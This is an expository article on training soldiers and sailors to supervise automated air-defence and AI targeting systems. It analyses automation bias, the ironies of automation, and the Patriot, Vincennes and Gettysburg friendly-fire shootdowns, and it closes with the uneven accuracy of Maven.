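# Training operators to supervise military AI systems

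## What a supervising operator does and must learn

Armed forces now use computers for much of the finding, identifying and attacking of targets. Radar software picks out aircraft and missiles, targeting programs search images and signals for things to strike, and some weapons and vehicles steer themselves. An operator still oversees each of these systems during a mission, and may have to approve what it proposes, stop it, or take over from it. This job requires different training from the job it replaced, and armed forces have been working out what that training should be since the first highly automated air-defence systems of the 1980s.

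Engineers call this way of working supervisory control. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, defined it as operators continually programming, and receiving information from, a computer that is connected to the task through sensors and effectors. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) adopt his definition in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, a study for the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, and note that it means the operator no longer controls the process directly but supervises the computer that does. In *Automation*, Sheridan divides the supervisor's work into six functions: planning, programming the computer, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening if necessary, and learning from experience.

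### One engagement under three kinds of control

The crew of Patriot, the U.S. Army's main air and missile defence system, is a clear example of supervising operators. Eighteen countries operate the system, according to *Patriot*, a reference entry from CSIS, a Washington research institute. A battery consists of a radar, several launchers, a power supply and a truck-mounted engagement control station, the only part that is crewed during an air battle. According to the U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), an officer and an enlisted soldier sit at two consoles in the station, and a third soldier handles communications. Some of the supervision happens before any aircraft appears, when battalion staff prepare the tactical data that go into the computers and the crew selects an operating mode according to the unit's standing procedures.

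An engagement begins when the radar detects an object and the computer starts a track, a running record of where the object is and how it moves. The track then needs an identity, such as friend, unknown or hostile, and a hostile track can become a target. According to the Army handbook chapter *Patriot Air Defense System*, the computer then sends a launch command to a launcher, the radar acquires the missile in flight, and the computer guides it until the missile's own seeker acquires the target. No operator steers the missile, but who identifies the track and who decides to fire varies.

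Under manual control, people do most or all of the task. Patriot has a manual mode only for identification. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes how the operator in this mode must judge a track by its location, speed, electronic emissions and response to an "identification friend or foe" query, a coded signal that friendly aircraft should answer. In a fully manual engagement, the operator would then rank the threats, choose a weapon and fire, having handled every piece of evidence himself.

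Under semi-automatic control, the computer detects, processes and ranks the threats, and the operator selects which to engage. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) calls this "in-the-loop" control because the system will not fire unless a person authorises it. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot before it was fielded in 1984, writes that the operator contributes outside information and context, such as whose aircraft it is likely to be and whether the rules of engagement allow a shot. However, identification has its own setting, so a crew can combine automatic identification with semi-automatic engagement. The operator is then approving a shot at something the computer has already labelled hostile, and his approval adds little protection unless he rechecks the label.

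Under automatic control, the system selects targets and fires unless a person halts it. The operators mostly monitor, though they can override the computer, engage targets themselves, or abort a missile already in flight. If they hesitate, the missile launches, whereas in semi-automatic mode hesitating holds fire. Hawley calls automatic mode "on-the-loop" control and uses the term "supervisory control" only for this mode. Sheridan's wording also covers semi-automatic operators, since they too work through a computer, and most of what follows applies to both kinds of operator.

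Neither mode suits every target. Hawley judged the automatic engagement logic too "brittle" to use against ordinary aircraft, because it could not reliably handle the unusual or ambiguous situations that are common in the lower airspace Patriot defends. Ballistic missiles, however, leave too little time for a person to take part in each step. Hawley also objects that automatic mode is nearly all-or-nothing, giving an operator few chances to influence an engagement as it unfolds. Other systems divide the work between operator and machine more finely. In 1978, Sheridan and Verplank proposed a scale of ten levels, which a Taylor & Francis summary describes as running from fully manual performance to full automation.

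### Targeting software and self-steering weapons

Targeting software such as the U.S. military's Maven Smart System is a type of decision-support system, which gives a person information or recommendations but leaves the decision to them. The operator's formal role resembles that of a Patriot operator in semi-automatic mode, since a recommendation has no effect until somebody acts on it, but the evidence is harder to inspect. A Patriot operator can check a track's speed and its reply to a query, whereas a recommendation that merges many sensors and reports may not show the data behind it. The operator has to know what data went into the recommendation, how old it is, and what information the software had no access to. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan list information overload and decision-making biases among ten problems that networked command systems pose for their supervisors.

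In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) argues that software that takes over technical detail can free people for larger choices, such as whether an attack complies with the law of war, but also encourages them to hand over judgement they ought to keep. Kahn regards the mere presence of a person in front of the machine as false reassurance.

With guided munitions, much of the supervisor's work moves to before launch. Kahn traces this change through the history of bombing. The Norden bombsight of the Second World War helped a bombardier calculate when to release. Vietnam-era operators marked the target with a laser, and by the late 1990s they could enter coordinates instead. Target-recognition software now in development lets the operator define a set of permitted targets and a "kill box", an area in which the weapon may look for them. Some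 munitions already loiter and search on their own. For these weapons, planning and programming matter most, because the operator may have no later chance to correct a mistake such as a kill box that includes a civilian road.

The operator of an uncrewed vehicle has more to do along the way. They assign a task, follow the vehicle's progress and decide whether to intervene if it departs from the plan. Sometimes the right decision is to leave the controls alone. Kahn gives an example from a crewed aircraft, the Navy's F/A-18. During a catapult launch, the flight computer sets the angle of the aircraft, and pilots keep their hands off the stick because correcting the angle manually makes a crash more likely. They must still monitor the launch closely, according to the flight manual.

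### What the operator has to know and be able to do

All of these jobs depend on situation awareness. Hawley and colleagues use the definition of the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what they will do in the near future. Suppose a new track appears on an air-defence display. The operator has to notice it, recognise that its height and speed fit an airliner, and anticipate that it will soon turn along an air route. An operator who has only noticed the track is not yet ready to approve or stop anything. Hawley and colleagues argue that situation awareness requires deep technical and tactical expertise, which better displays can support but cannot replace.

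They also distinguish between knowledge, skills and competencies. Knowledge is background information, or "knowing about". A skill, or "knowing how to do", is a task or group of tasks that someone can carry out to a given level of proficiency. A competency covers the whole job and combines several skills, which the operator must bring up to a fixed standard in stated circumstances. An operator who can explain an identification query has knowledge, and one who can send it and read the result correctly at the console has a skill. Competency would mean handling a crowded air picture to the unit's standard, with a radio link down and an ambiguous track closing.

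Hawley and colleagues warn that a trainee could meet the standard for each task and still be "clueless" about fighting the air battle. An examiner can check equipment setup step by step because it follows a fixed order, but in an air battle the cues on the display determine what to do next, and several courses of action may lead to the same good outcome.

They also distinguish routine expertise from adaptive expertise. Routine expertise is skill at the job when events are as expected and the equipment works properly. Adaptive expertise is skill at recognising and handling events that training did not cover, including errors by the automation. Hawley and colleagues, who wrote after Patriot units had shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, argue that adaptive expertise depends on routine expertise, because a crew that has not mastered normal operations has no basis for noticing that something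 is abnormal. An operator progresses from routine to adaptive expertise largely by developing a good mental model, an understanding of how the system works that lets him predict what it will do. Operators without one can follow instructions while things go well, but do not know what to do when something goes wrong.

### Relying on the machine too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. It can lead operators into error even when they have formal authority to overrule the system. Kahn and colleagues divide these errors into errors of omission and errors of commission. An error of omission occurs when a person fails to act because the automation gave no alert. For example, the computer marks an attacking aircraft as friendly, and an operator who has stopped checking lets it through. An error of commission occurs when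 a person follows a wrong instruction, for instance by approving a shot at an airliner labelled as a missile.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault, in which operators reject a machine's output when it is right or more reliable than the alternative. Hawley and colleagues cite research showing that operators leave a system unused if they do not trust it. They add that air-defence crews cannot do this because they must fight with the equipment they have. In such crews, aversion would more likely show up as needless overrides or time lost redoing the computer's work.

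Operators must learn to rely on the system as much as its accuracy in the present conditions justifies. This calibrated reliance lies between what Hawley and colleagues call "blind faith and wholesale mistrust". They want every decision to shoot or hold fire to come from conscious problem-solving, never from acquiescence. An observer will find that hard to verify, because as long as the system is right, an operator who thinks through each decision and one who agrees with everything produce the same record.

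### The ironies of automation

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why people in this position tend to become less able to do what their employers keep them for. She was writing about industrial plants run by computer, where designers tended to regard human operators as unreliable and tried to remove them. The designers could not automate everything, so operators kept the remaining tasks, mainly watching for faults and taking over when one occurred.

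Taking over requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced plant operator changes a setting with a few well-timed actions, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. Bainbridge argued that an expert who has spent long enough monitoring performs like a novice again and cannot easily tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from his own clumsy correction. Yet operators usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which is when they need more than average skill.

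Thinking suffers as well. People retrieve knowledge easily only if they use it often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. They also need time to form a picture of its current state, and someone monitoring the process who must suddenly intervene doesn't have that time. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

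The monitoring that automation leaves to the operator is difficult. Even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can replace continuous watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. A person also cannot check a computer's decisions in real time if the computer is there because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can. The operator can only judge whether the result seems acceptable, and Bainbridge doubted that operators had the means to do even that.

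Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching the process to manual. She took this as a sign of how much skill matters to the people who have it, though it might look like algorithm aversion. Her reason was that an operator with no chance to practise has a job that is both very boring and very responsible.

Bainbridge's argument does not fully apply to weapons. A Patriot operator never steers the missile, so he risks losing skill at judging identity, reading a tactical situation and deciding under pressure, rather than fine manual timing. She also allowed that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice in their normal work, but air defence offers little of that practice. An Army general quoted by Hawley described the duty as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". *The ironies of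 automation still going strong at 30*, a review of cases from three fields, found that the ironies Bainbridge described remained even though technology had become faster and more reliable.

### Why automation adds to the training

Hawley and colleagues conclude that automation changes what operators must learn and often makes their preparation more demanding, even though the system does more of the work. Supervisors still have to understand the air battle to tell a good recommendation from a bad one. They also have to learn how the computer reaches its results and where it is likely to fail.

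The operator also loses the usual way of learning. On a manual system, a beginner starts with simple situations and works up to hard ones. Automated equipment often handles the simple ones itself, so the beginner cannot build up gradually. The psychologist Gary Klein, whom Hawley and colleagues cite, adds that software which filters information can hide the cues newcomers need to learn to recognise patterns, and can make users passive. The problem may not show in early crews. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

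Operators need another way to practise skills that they no longer use on the job. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in each shift or, if that was impossible, time on a simulator. A crude simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, so she wanted training to teach general strategies for handling unfamiliar situations. She thought it perverse to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence that the instructions lack. As a final irony, she noted that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the greatest investment in training.

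Relying too heavily on training may backfire. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) takes Bainbridge's idea of a solution that worsens its own problem and applies it to the standard remedies of human-factors engineering, including training. For example, a course that rehearses the same few malfunctions could lead crews to treat the abnormal as routine. Hawley and colleagues also saw that danger, and they left a more basic question open for research, which is whether operators can master the job by practising only on automated equipment or must first learn it in a setting where the machine does less.

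## What the Patriot and Vincennes shootdowns showed about training

In the first two weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, U.S. Patriot crews shot down a British Tornado and a U.S. Navy F-18, killing three airmen. Both times the computer reported an incoming missile that did not exist, and the people supervising it let the shot go ahead. Investigators partly blamed the Army's crew training. In 1988, however, the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an airliner that the ship's computer had tracked correctly, so teaching operators to distrust the machine would not be enough.

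### The Tornado

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, shortly before midnight GMT on 22 March. The RAF board of inquiry's findings are in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). As the pilot began his descent, at about 18,000 feet, a Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Their display showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions, coming straight at them. They sent an identification query and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence. Their missile killed the pilot and navigator instantly. U.S. Central Command, which ran the war, found that the crew had followed existing procedures and had not been negligent, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

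The computer recognised missiles by their flight profile and other features, including the lack of a reply to the query. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types in use worldwide, and a jet descending towards Ali Al Salem met them. The RAF board thought the criteria should have matched the known threat in Iraq.

A reply from the Tornado's transponder would have prevented the mistake. The encrypted transponder had a fault, probably a loss of power, and the aircrew got no cockpit warning. Coalition aircraft also replied to a simpler, unencrypted signal, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The Cove, an Australian Army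 site, notes that the other Tornado in the pair had a working transponder. A crew with the full picture might have worked out that the unidentified track was that aircraft's partner.

The board described the Patriot crew as fully trained, but their instructors had concentrated on generic threats and not taught them which threats to expect in Iraq or how to identify a false alarm. They had also taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The board believed that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

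The board listed eight contributory factors without ranking them, and counted firing doctrine and training as one factor. Training probably mattered less here than the loose criteria and the missing equipment. A crew who knew that a descending jet could look like a missile might have held fire for part of that minute, but they would have been risking their lives, with almost no way to check the label.

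### The F-18

Training had more to do with the second shootdown, at least in Hawley's account. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted targets checked again before any further shot. Patriot's automatic mode gave them few points at which to intervene, so they improvised one by keeping the batteries in automatic mode for ballistic missiles but putting the launchers on standby. The computer could still choose a target, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready".

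On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18C over central Iraq, back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. Electromagnetic interference caused Patriot to falsely report a ballistic missile. The tactical director, supervising the batteries from the battalion's command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant them to prepare for a possible engagement. But only the launchers' standby status was keeping the system from firing, and the computer fired as soon as a launcher became ready. In semi-automatic mode, the same order would not have launched a missile, because a crew would still have had to authorise the shot.

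The interceptor then flew towards a nonexistent target. This type of missile switches on its seeker as it nears the target, and the seeker found White's aircraft. Hawley doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged an F-18.

According to Hawley, the tactical director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair and accused the board of hindsight bias. In his view, the crews in both shootdowns had done what the Army trained them to do, and their commanders had encouraged them to believe the system was more reliable than it was.

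Ordinary schooling probably could not have prevented this error. Commanders adopted the standby procedure after 22 March and it failed on 2 April, so crews had eleven days at most to learn it. Somebody needed to rehearse the new procedure with the whole battalion before relying on it, and to check what each order would now cause the computer to do. The design was also at fault, because the same order from a commander could be either a precaution or a command to fire, depending on a setting at another post.

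### Conflicting accounts

According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, Central Command's investigators instead said that a Patriot battery mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile and notified the Information Coordination Center, which wrongly designated the jet's flight path as a missile track. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the investigators found that two batteries had made the mistake and that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures. The published summary did not specify the procedures, so this finding is difficult to weigh against Hawley's claim that the crews acted as trained.

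Sources also disagree about the mode. A 2019 Center for Naval Analyses report, cited in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, describes an operator who approved the computer's recommendation to fire on the F-18 "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him", which would be semi-automatic control. Kahn and colleagues likewise write that Patriot was in semi-automatic mode in some of the 2003 incidents, and that a person confirmed the engagement of a misidentified track. The Ministry of Defence does not name the mode in the Tornado case, but its description of a crew deciding whether to fire fits semi-automatic control better than automatic.

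The two explanations of the F-18 case imply different training. If Hawley is right, the people involved needed to know what state the system was in and what their orders would do. If the Center for Naval Analyses is right, the operator needed the habit of checking a recommendation before approving it. A crew could be good at one and bad at the other.

Hawley counts the two times Patriot shot down friendly aircraft. Kahn and colleagues also count a third friendly fire incident, in which a Patriot system mistakenly tracked an American fighter and the fighter bombed a radar in response, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*.

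### What investigators said about training

The Army's board of inquiry criticised Patriot training for emphasising "rote drills" over "the exercise of high-level judgment". It called the system "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard". Hawley and colleagues, who quote these findings, explain that the Army taught air-battle work much as it taught crews to set up the equipment. Crews mastered routines, but combat demands a wider and less predictable range of actions. Hawley adds that units concentrated on getting crews certified for the duty rota, and treated a correctly executed drill as proof that a crew was ready. He says crews who know only drills become as "brittle" as the software when something unusual happens.

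Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, similarly complained of a "lack of vigilance", of operators who did not take in what their displays showed, and of "absolute trust in automation". He asked the Army Research Laboratory to investigate, and its staff spent much of 2004 reading records, interviewing people and watching crews train. They recommended that the Army redefine the operator's role to give operators real oversight, and reconsider how much expertise the job required.

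The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, put more weight on Patriot itself and the systems around it. According to SpaceNews, the board concluded that the military had given Patriot too much autonomy, that systems for telling friend from enemy had worked poorly, and that nobody could combine Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors. Kahn and colleagues report that the board also faulted the displays, the software and the Army's philosophy for operating the system.

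The board's figures, which Brookings reports, help explain why trusting the label was so dangerous. In the first 30 days of combat there were nine ballistic missile attacks and 41,000 aircraft sorties. If the computer had wrongly labelled just one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, crews would have seen about four false missiles alongside nine real ones, and nearly a third of the missile labels would have been wrong. Crews who had prepared for heavy missile attacks had no reason to think about the problem this way. By Hawley's count, two of Patriot's eleven engagements hit friendly aircraft.

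The board wanted training to include confusing and complex scenarios with "unbriefed surprises", events the crew had not been warned about. Hawley and colleagues supported this but cautioned that an instructor could add a false missile track and a silent transponder to the old exercises and consider the problem solved. They argued that the events of 2003 were examples of a much larger class of anomalies, and that the next war would produce others.

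### The warnings from 1992

Hawley argues that the Army had plenty of warning. Patriot crews first used automatic mode in combat in 1991, against Iraqi Scud missiles. Anecdotal reports described near misses with friendly aircraft, but the Army came home delighted with the system. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper on what automation research implied for air defence, and urged the developers of the system and its training to be cautious about automatic mode. He "got nowhere". The Army then used less experienced crews and gave both individuals and crews less training. Operational tests before 2003 produced some of the same kinds of incident, and the Army did not act on those either.

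This account is one man's recollection that his own prediction was correct, and the original paper was unpublished. He reports that a senior member of the Army's investigating team later read it and told him it had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in the war. Other evidence supports the general picture. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes a 2003 Army briefing, which said that the officers who control Patriot engagements had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for twelve years, and that some of the skills they needed for situation awareness had "atrophied". According to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, the Defense Science Board called the underlying problem "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it.

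### When an untrained crew makes a system automatic

Hawley's best-known conclusion from this is that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". A crew in semi-automatic mode that approves every target the computer marks as hostile will shoot at the same things as a battery in automatic mode, only slightly later. The dispute over modes therefore matters less for judging the crews than it first appears.

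The Pentagon has long required "positive human control" over systems like Patriot. Hawley writes that nobody clearly defined this requirement, and that officials would accept little more than "a warm body at the system's control station" as meeting it.

However, his argument does not imply that a longer course would give people back control. He says he is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for this job, because people are so bad at staying vigilant and keeping the broad awareness they need to intervene well. He thinks reliable supervision of a complex automated system is, in many respects, too much to ask of people.

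### What changed after 2003

After the F-18 shootdown, the Air Force, which controls Patriot units in wartime, first barred them from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask, so this effectively took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, no more missiles came. Similar restrictions were still in place when Hawley wrote in 2017.

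The Army also changed its training, and Hawley thinks perhaps the most important change was accepting that the system can be wrong. Instructors added incidents like those of 2003 to the exercises and began teaching trainees how to query the system to confirm or refute its identification of a track. The Army also added more oversight of the decisions that lead to a launch.

But in Hawley's account, the Army added these to an old curriculum. It had not substantially lengthened its courses or adopted the new approaches that researchers recommended, and it still moved soldiers out of hands-on air-battle jobs before they became truly proficient. His strongest evidence is that crews who had trained on incidents like those of 2003 still had them in operational tests of new Patriot software, especially when a test departed from its script and presented unfamiliar situations.

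Later evidence mostly concerns doctrine. Brookings cites an Army manual that allows crews to engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, which Hawley calls semi-automatic, "to reduce the risk of fratricide". For ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, crews may choose either mode and typically use automatic. This rule would not necessarily have saved either aircraft in 2003, because it protects an aircraft only once somebody has recognised it as one. The computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, and it fired at the F-18 while pursuing a supposed ballistic missile.

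### The Vincennes

The USS Vincennes was one of the first ships with Aegis, the Navy's computerised air-defence system. In 1988, during the Iran-Iraq war, its crew mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an Iranian fighter and shot it down, killing nearly 300 people.

Kahn and colleagues report that Aegis worked correctly and identified a civilian aircraft that was climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft that was descending, as an attacker might. The crew were under extreme stress. Their ship was fighting Iranian vessels, intelligence had warned of an assault that weekend, and a year earlier an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, so they already feared an attack when the ambiguous aircraft approached.

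The Vincennes case looks more like a failure of situation awareness than "algorithm aversion", the bias against automation that Kahn and colleagues see in it. An operator has to take in a machine's output before rejecting it, and by their own account the crew did not seem to recognise what Aegis was showing. Training could help if it gave crews practice at checking an aircraft's height and identity while other things were going wrong. Design may also deserve some of the blame, because correct data in a computer can still be hard to read on a display. The Navy responded with more than ten years of research, which led it to emphasise adaptive decision-making and the training of whole teams.

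### Two doctrines for similar machines

Aegis and Patriot have almost the same capabilities, and their crews can choose from much the same modes. Aegis divides automatic identification into three functions that the crew can switch on separately. One sends identification queries within a chosen area, one assigns identities, and one removes false tracks, such as those caused by weather.

Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot because ballistic missiles are so fast, while the Navy preferred to rely on people. Several qualified sailors, both officers and enlisted, help identify a track, and they can do so manually even when Aegis is in an autonomous mode. Kahn and colleagues quote a 1991 Navy training manual that warns that the identification equipment may be faulty and recommends getting as many aircraft as possible to look at a contact that does not reply.

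They conclude that an organisation's habits can push operators towards trusting the machine or towards trusting themselves, and that both carry risks. The contrast is useful, but the evidence for it is thin. The manual appeared three years after the Vincennes shootdown, so it isn't evidence of what that crew had learned. It also encourages less scepticism than it first seems to, because under its instructions, sailors should assume that a contact is an enemy if time is short and no correct reply comes. A Navy crew following that advice could have fired on the Tornado too.

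How much operators should trust the system may also depend on the mission. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a Naval War College paper, describes how the Navy normally sets Aegis in peacetime so that it cannot fire without an operator's permission. Montgomery imagines a destroyer with this setting in the South China Sea. When supersonic missiles appear, the crew has under five seconds to react after the alarm sounds, and the missiles hit the ship. She observes that peacetime training teaches sailors to trust human judgement over the machine, but in wartime they may need to trust the machine to survive. Neither lesson is much help to crews in a tense area between peace and war.

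### The Gettysburg

In December 2024, a Navy crew made a mistake much like the Patriot crews'. The cruiser USS Gettysburg was protecting the carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea from drones and missiles launched by the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen. Late on 21 December GMT, the cruiser's crew mistook two F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier for Houthi anti-ship missiles and fired a missile at each. The two aviators in the first aircraft ejected before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other aircraft. A heavily redacted version of the Navy's investigation came out a year later.

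The investigators found serious gaps in training. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the cruiser was responsible for the strike group's air defence but had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. It had rejoined three days before the shootdown, and its crew took no part in planning that day's attack on Yemen. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) quotes a strike group official who wished that an earlier joint exercise had lasted longer than two days. The official said the ships had to tick off each item and move on, with no chance to discover what did not work and try another way.

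The equipment was also failing. Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been unreliable for weeks and was down for about three hours that evening. The cruiser's identification system had frequent faults, and the sailors on watch did not know it was not working. They believed all friendly aircraft had landed, and they had marked the two jets as "unknown". The investigators blamed an "expectation and false belief" that both systems were working properly.

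The Gettysburg's crew were therefore in much the same position as the soldiers who shot down the Tornado. In both cases, operators saw no sign that an aircraft was friendly and did not know that the equipment for identifying it had failed. A missing reply is evidence that an aircraft is not friendly only if the equipment would have picked up a reply. Operators can learn to ask whether it would have, but somebody also has to tell them about faults, and nobody told the crew.

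Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that investigators found fault throughout the chain of command, including too much reliance on the accuracy of the ship's technology. Kahn and colleagues associate this error with the Army, but the Navy's doctrinal preference for human judgement had not prevented it.

The investigators blamed the captain most heavily, finding his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" given all the information available. He had low situation awareness, and his team could not help him regain it. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists three contributing causes: too little training with the rest of the group, a lack of cohesion across it, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup means subordinates speak up firmly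 when they think a superior is making a mistake. The problems extended beyond the ship, as nearly five minutes passed after the first report of the engagement without the strike group's battle watch captain ordering a cease-fire.

The official findings give training a larger role in this shootdown than in the other three, though the crew's weaknesses might not have led to a shootdown if its equipment had worked. The Navy acted on both problems, starting 15 training initiatives and spending more than $55 million to correct faults in Aegis. Engineers found that the identification problem also affected ships other than cruisers, so retraining only the Gettysburg's crew would have left sailors on other ships trusting the same faulty signal.

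## Teaching operators what a system can and cannot do

The soldiers who shot down the Tornado did not know that a descending jet could match the computer's description of a missile. Operators can learn facts like this in a classroom if somebody has discovered them and passed them on. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviewed research on why people rely on machines inappropriately. Drawing on that review, Hawley and colleagues say that when automation is imperfect, training must cover how reliable the system is likely to be, what causes its errors, and how the conditions of use change its reliability.

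A Patriot crew in 2003 would have needed to learn roughly how often the computer was wrong when it labeled an object a missile, what it based that label on, and that false labels were more likely near an air base where friendly jets were descending. The crew would have needed the error rate to know how often to expect a false label, and the causes to know which labels to doubt.

### Mental models and memorised steps

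An operator who knows why a system fails can work out what it may do in a case no instructor has covered. Suppose the Army had responded to the loss of the Tornado with a drill that required crews to query a "missile" again if it was descending towards a friendly airfield. The drill would have prepared crews for a second Tornado, but not for a jet diving over open desert to escape ground fire. A crew with a correct mental model would see that this jet could also fit the computer's broad criteria for a missile, and would query it without a drill.

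Jatho and Kroll (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence*, illustrate the same point with a detail of the Vincennes shootdown. Aegis had given the airliner a track number, then reused that number for a fighter jet far from the ship. When somebody asked what the contact with the old number was doing, the operator read the display correctly and reported a descending fighter, but this was the wrong aircraft. A sailor who knew that Aegis could reassign numbers would have had a reason to check whether this one still belonged to the airliner. This account differs from Kahn and colleagues' version, which suggests that the crew simply overlooked what Aegis was showing.

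A wrong mental model of a system can be as dangerous as having none. In Hawley's account, a wrong model may have led to the F-18 shootdown. Instructors can look for such errors by asking trainees, before an exercise, to predict what the system will do.

### How learned AI differs

Engineers wrote Patriot's classification criteria, so an instructor with access to the criteria could work out which friendly aircraft might meet them. Developers train a modern image classifier on labelled examples instead of writing criteria for it. A training program adjusts the classifier's internal settings until its answers match the labels. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book about the Pentagon's Project Maven, reports that a single algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled images. The choice of images largely determines what the classifier does well, but the instructor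 still has no list of the cases in which it will fail.

Such a classifier usually gives an answer even when the scene is unlike anything in its training data. Jatho and Kroll call the result "knowledgeless, baseless guidance". Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (2021) describes an example from an Air Force test. An experimental program had learned to find a single surface-to-surface missile using data from a sensor pointed at an oblique angle. Testers then gave it data from another sensor, which was pointed almost straight down at several missiles. The program was right about 25% of the time but estimated its accuracy at 90%. Major General Daniel Simpson blamed the training data.

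Operators of machine-learning systems need to know what the training data contained and to ask how the scene in front of them differs, for example in season, sensor or camouflage. A course also has to be specific about these conditions. Jatho and Kroll note that a model trained to cope with one kind of image distortion may match people on that kind without improving on any other, so teaching operators that "it can handle poor images" would mislead them. A Ukrainian weapon maker quoted by Air Force Times was more precise, saying that autonomous targeting is effective in "massive offensive operations, where targets are not camouflaged". An enemy who learns of such a limit will try to exploit it, so a system's accuracy in one month is a poor guide to its accuracy in the next.

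### Why an average misleads

Suppose a classifier labels 95% of vehicles correctly in clear desert and 70% in snow. If 80% of its cases come from the desert and 20% from snow, its average accuracy is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%. Out of 1,000 vehicles, it mislabels 40 of the 800 in the desert and 60 of the 200 in snow. An operator who has learned only the average would expect 20 mistakes in snow instead of 60, and would trust the classifier too much there. The same operator would expect 80 mistakes in the desert instead of 40, and might waste time on needless checks.

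The average also depends on the mix of cases. If the unit moves somewhere with snow on the ground all winter, accuracy falls to 70% even though the software has not changed. Hawley and colleagues cite research by Wickens, Dixon and Ambinder which found that automation less than 75% reliable was worse than no automation. The threshold surely varies between tasks, but if it held here, the unit should switch the classifier off in snow, and an operator who had learned only the 90% figure would not know to do so.

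Even when accuracy is reported separately for each condition, missing a tank and labelling a tractor as a tank both count as one error. An operator who approves strikes needs to know how often each happens. False labels matter most where real targets are rare, as they were when the Patriot system falsely reported missiles.

Hawley and colleagues cite other researchers who say training should aim for "situation-specific trust", in which operators learn to recognise when the system works well and when its advice is suspect. Hawley and colleagues support the idea but are not sure that even well-prepared crews can do this.

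### Published figures for Maven

Maven's accuracy has varied in much the same way. Kyiv Independent's *Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields* cites 2024 Bloomberg reporting that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, but that Maven's accuracy fell to 30% in snow. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, another summary of Bloomberg's reporting, explains that the training data emphasised deserts. Neither summary gives the soldiers' accuracy in snow, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the software and how much from tanks being harder for anyone to see.

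Other figures for Maven are hard to reconcile. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that a week into the first combat trials, the system identified people, vehicles and types of building in drone video with about 80% accuracy. Kraus (2026), reviewing Manson's book in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, says that Maven's early detections were wrong more than half the time. The testers may have counted different things in different footage. An instructor would need to know what they counted, and in which footage, before using either figure.

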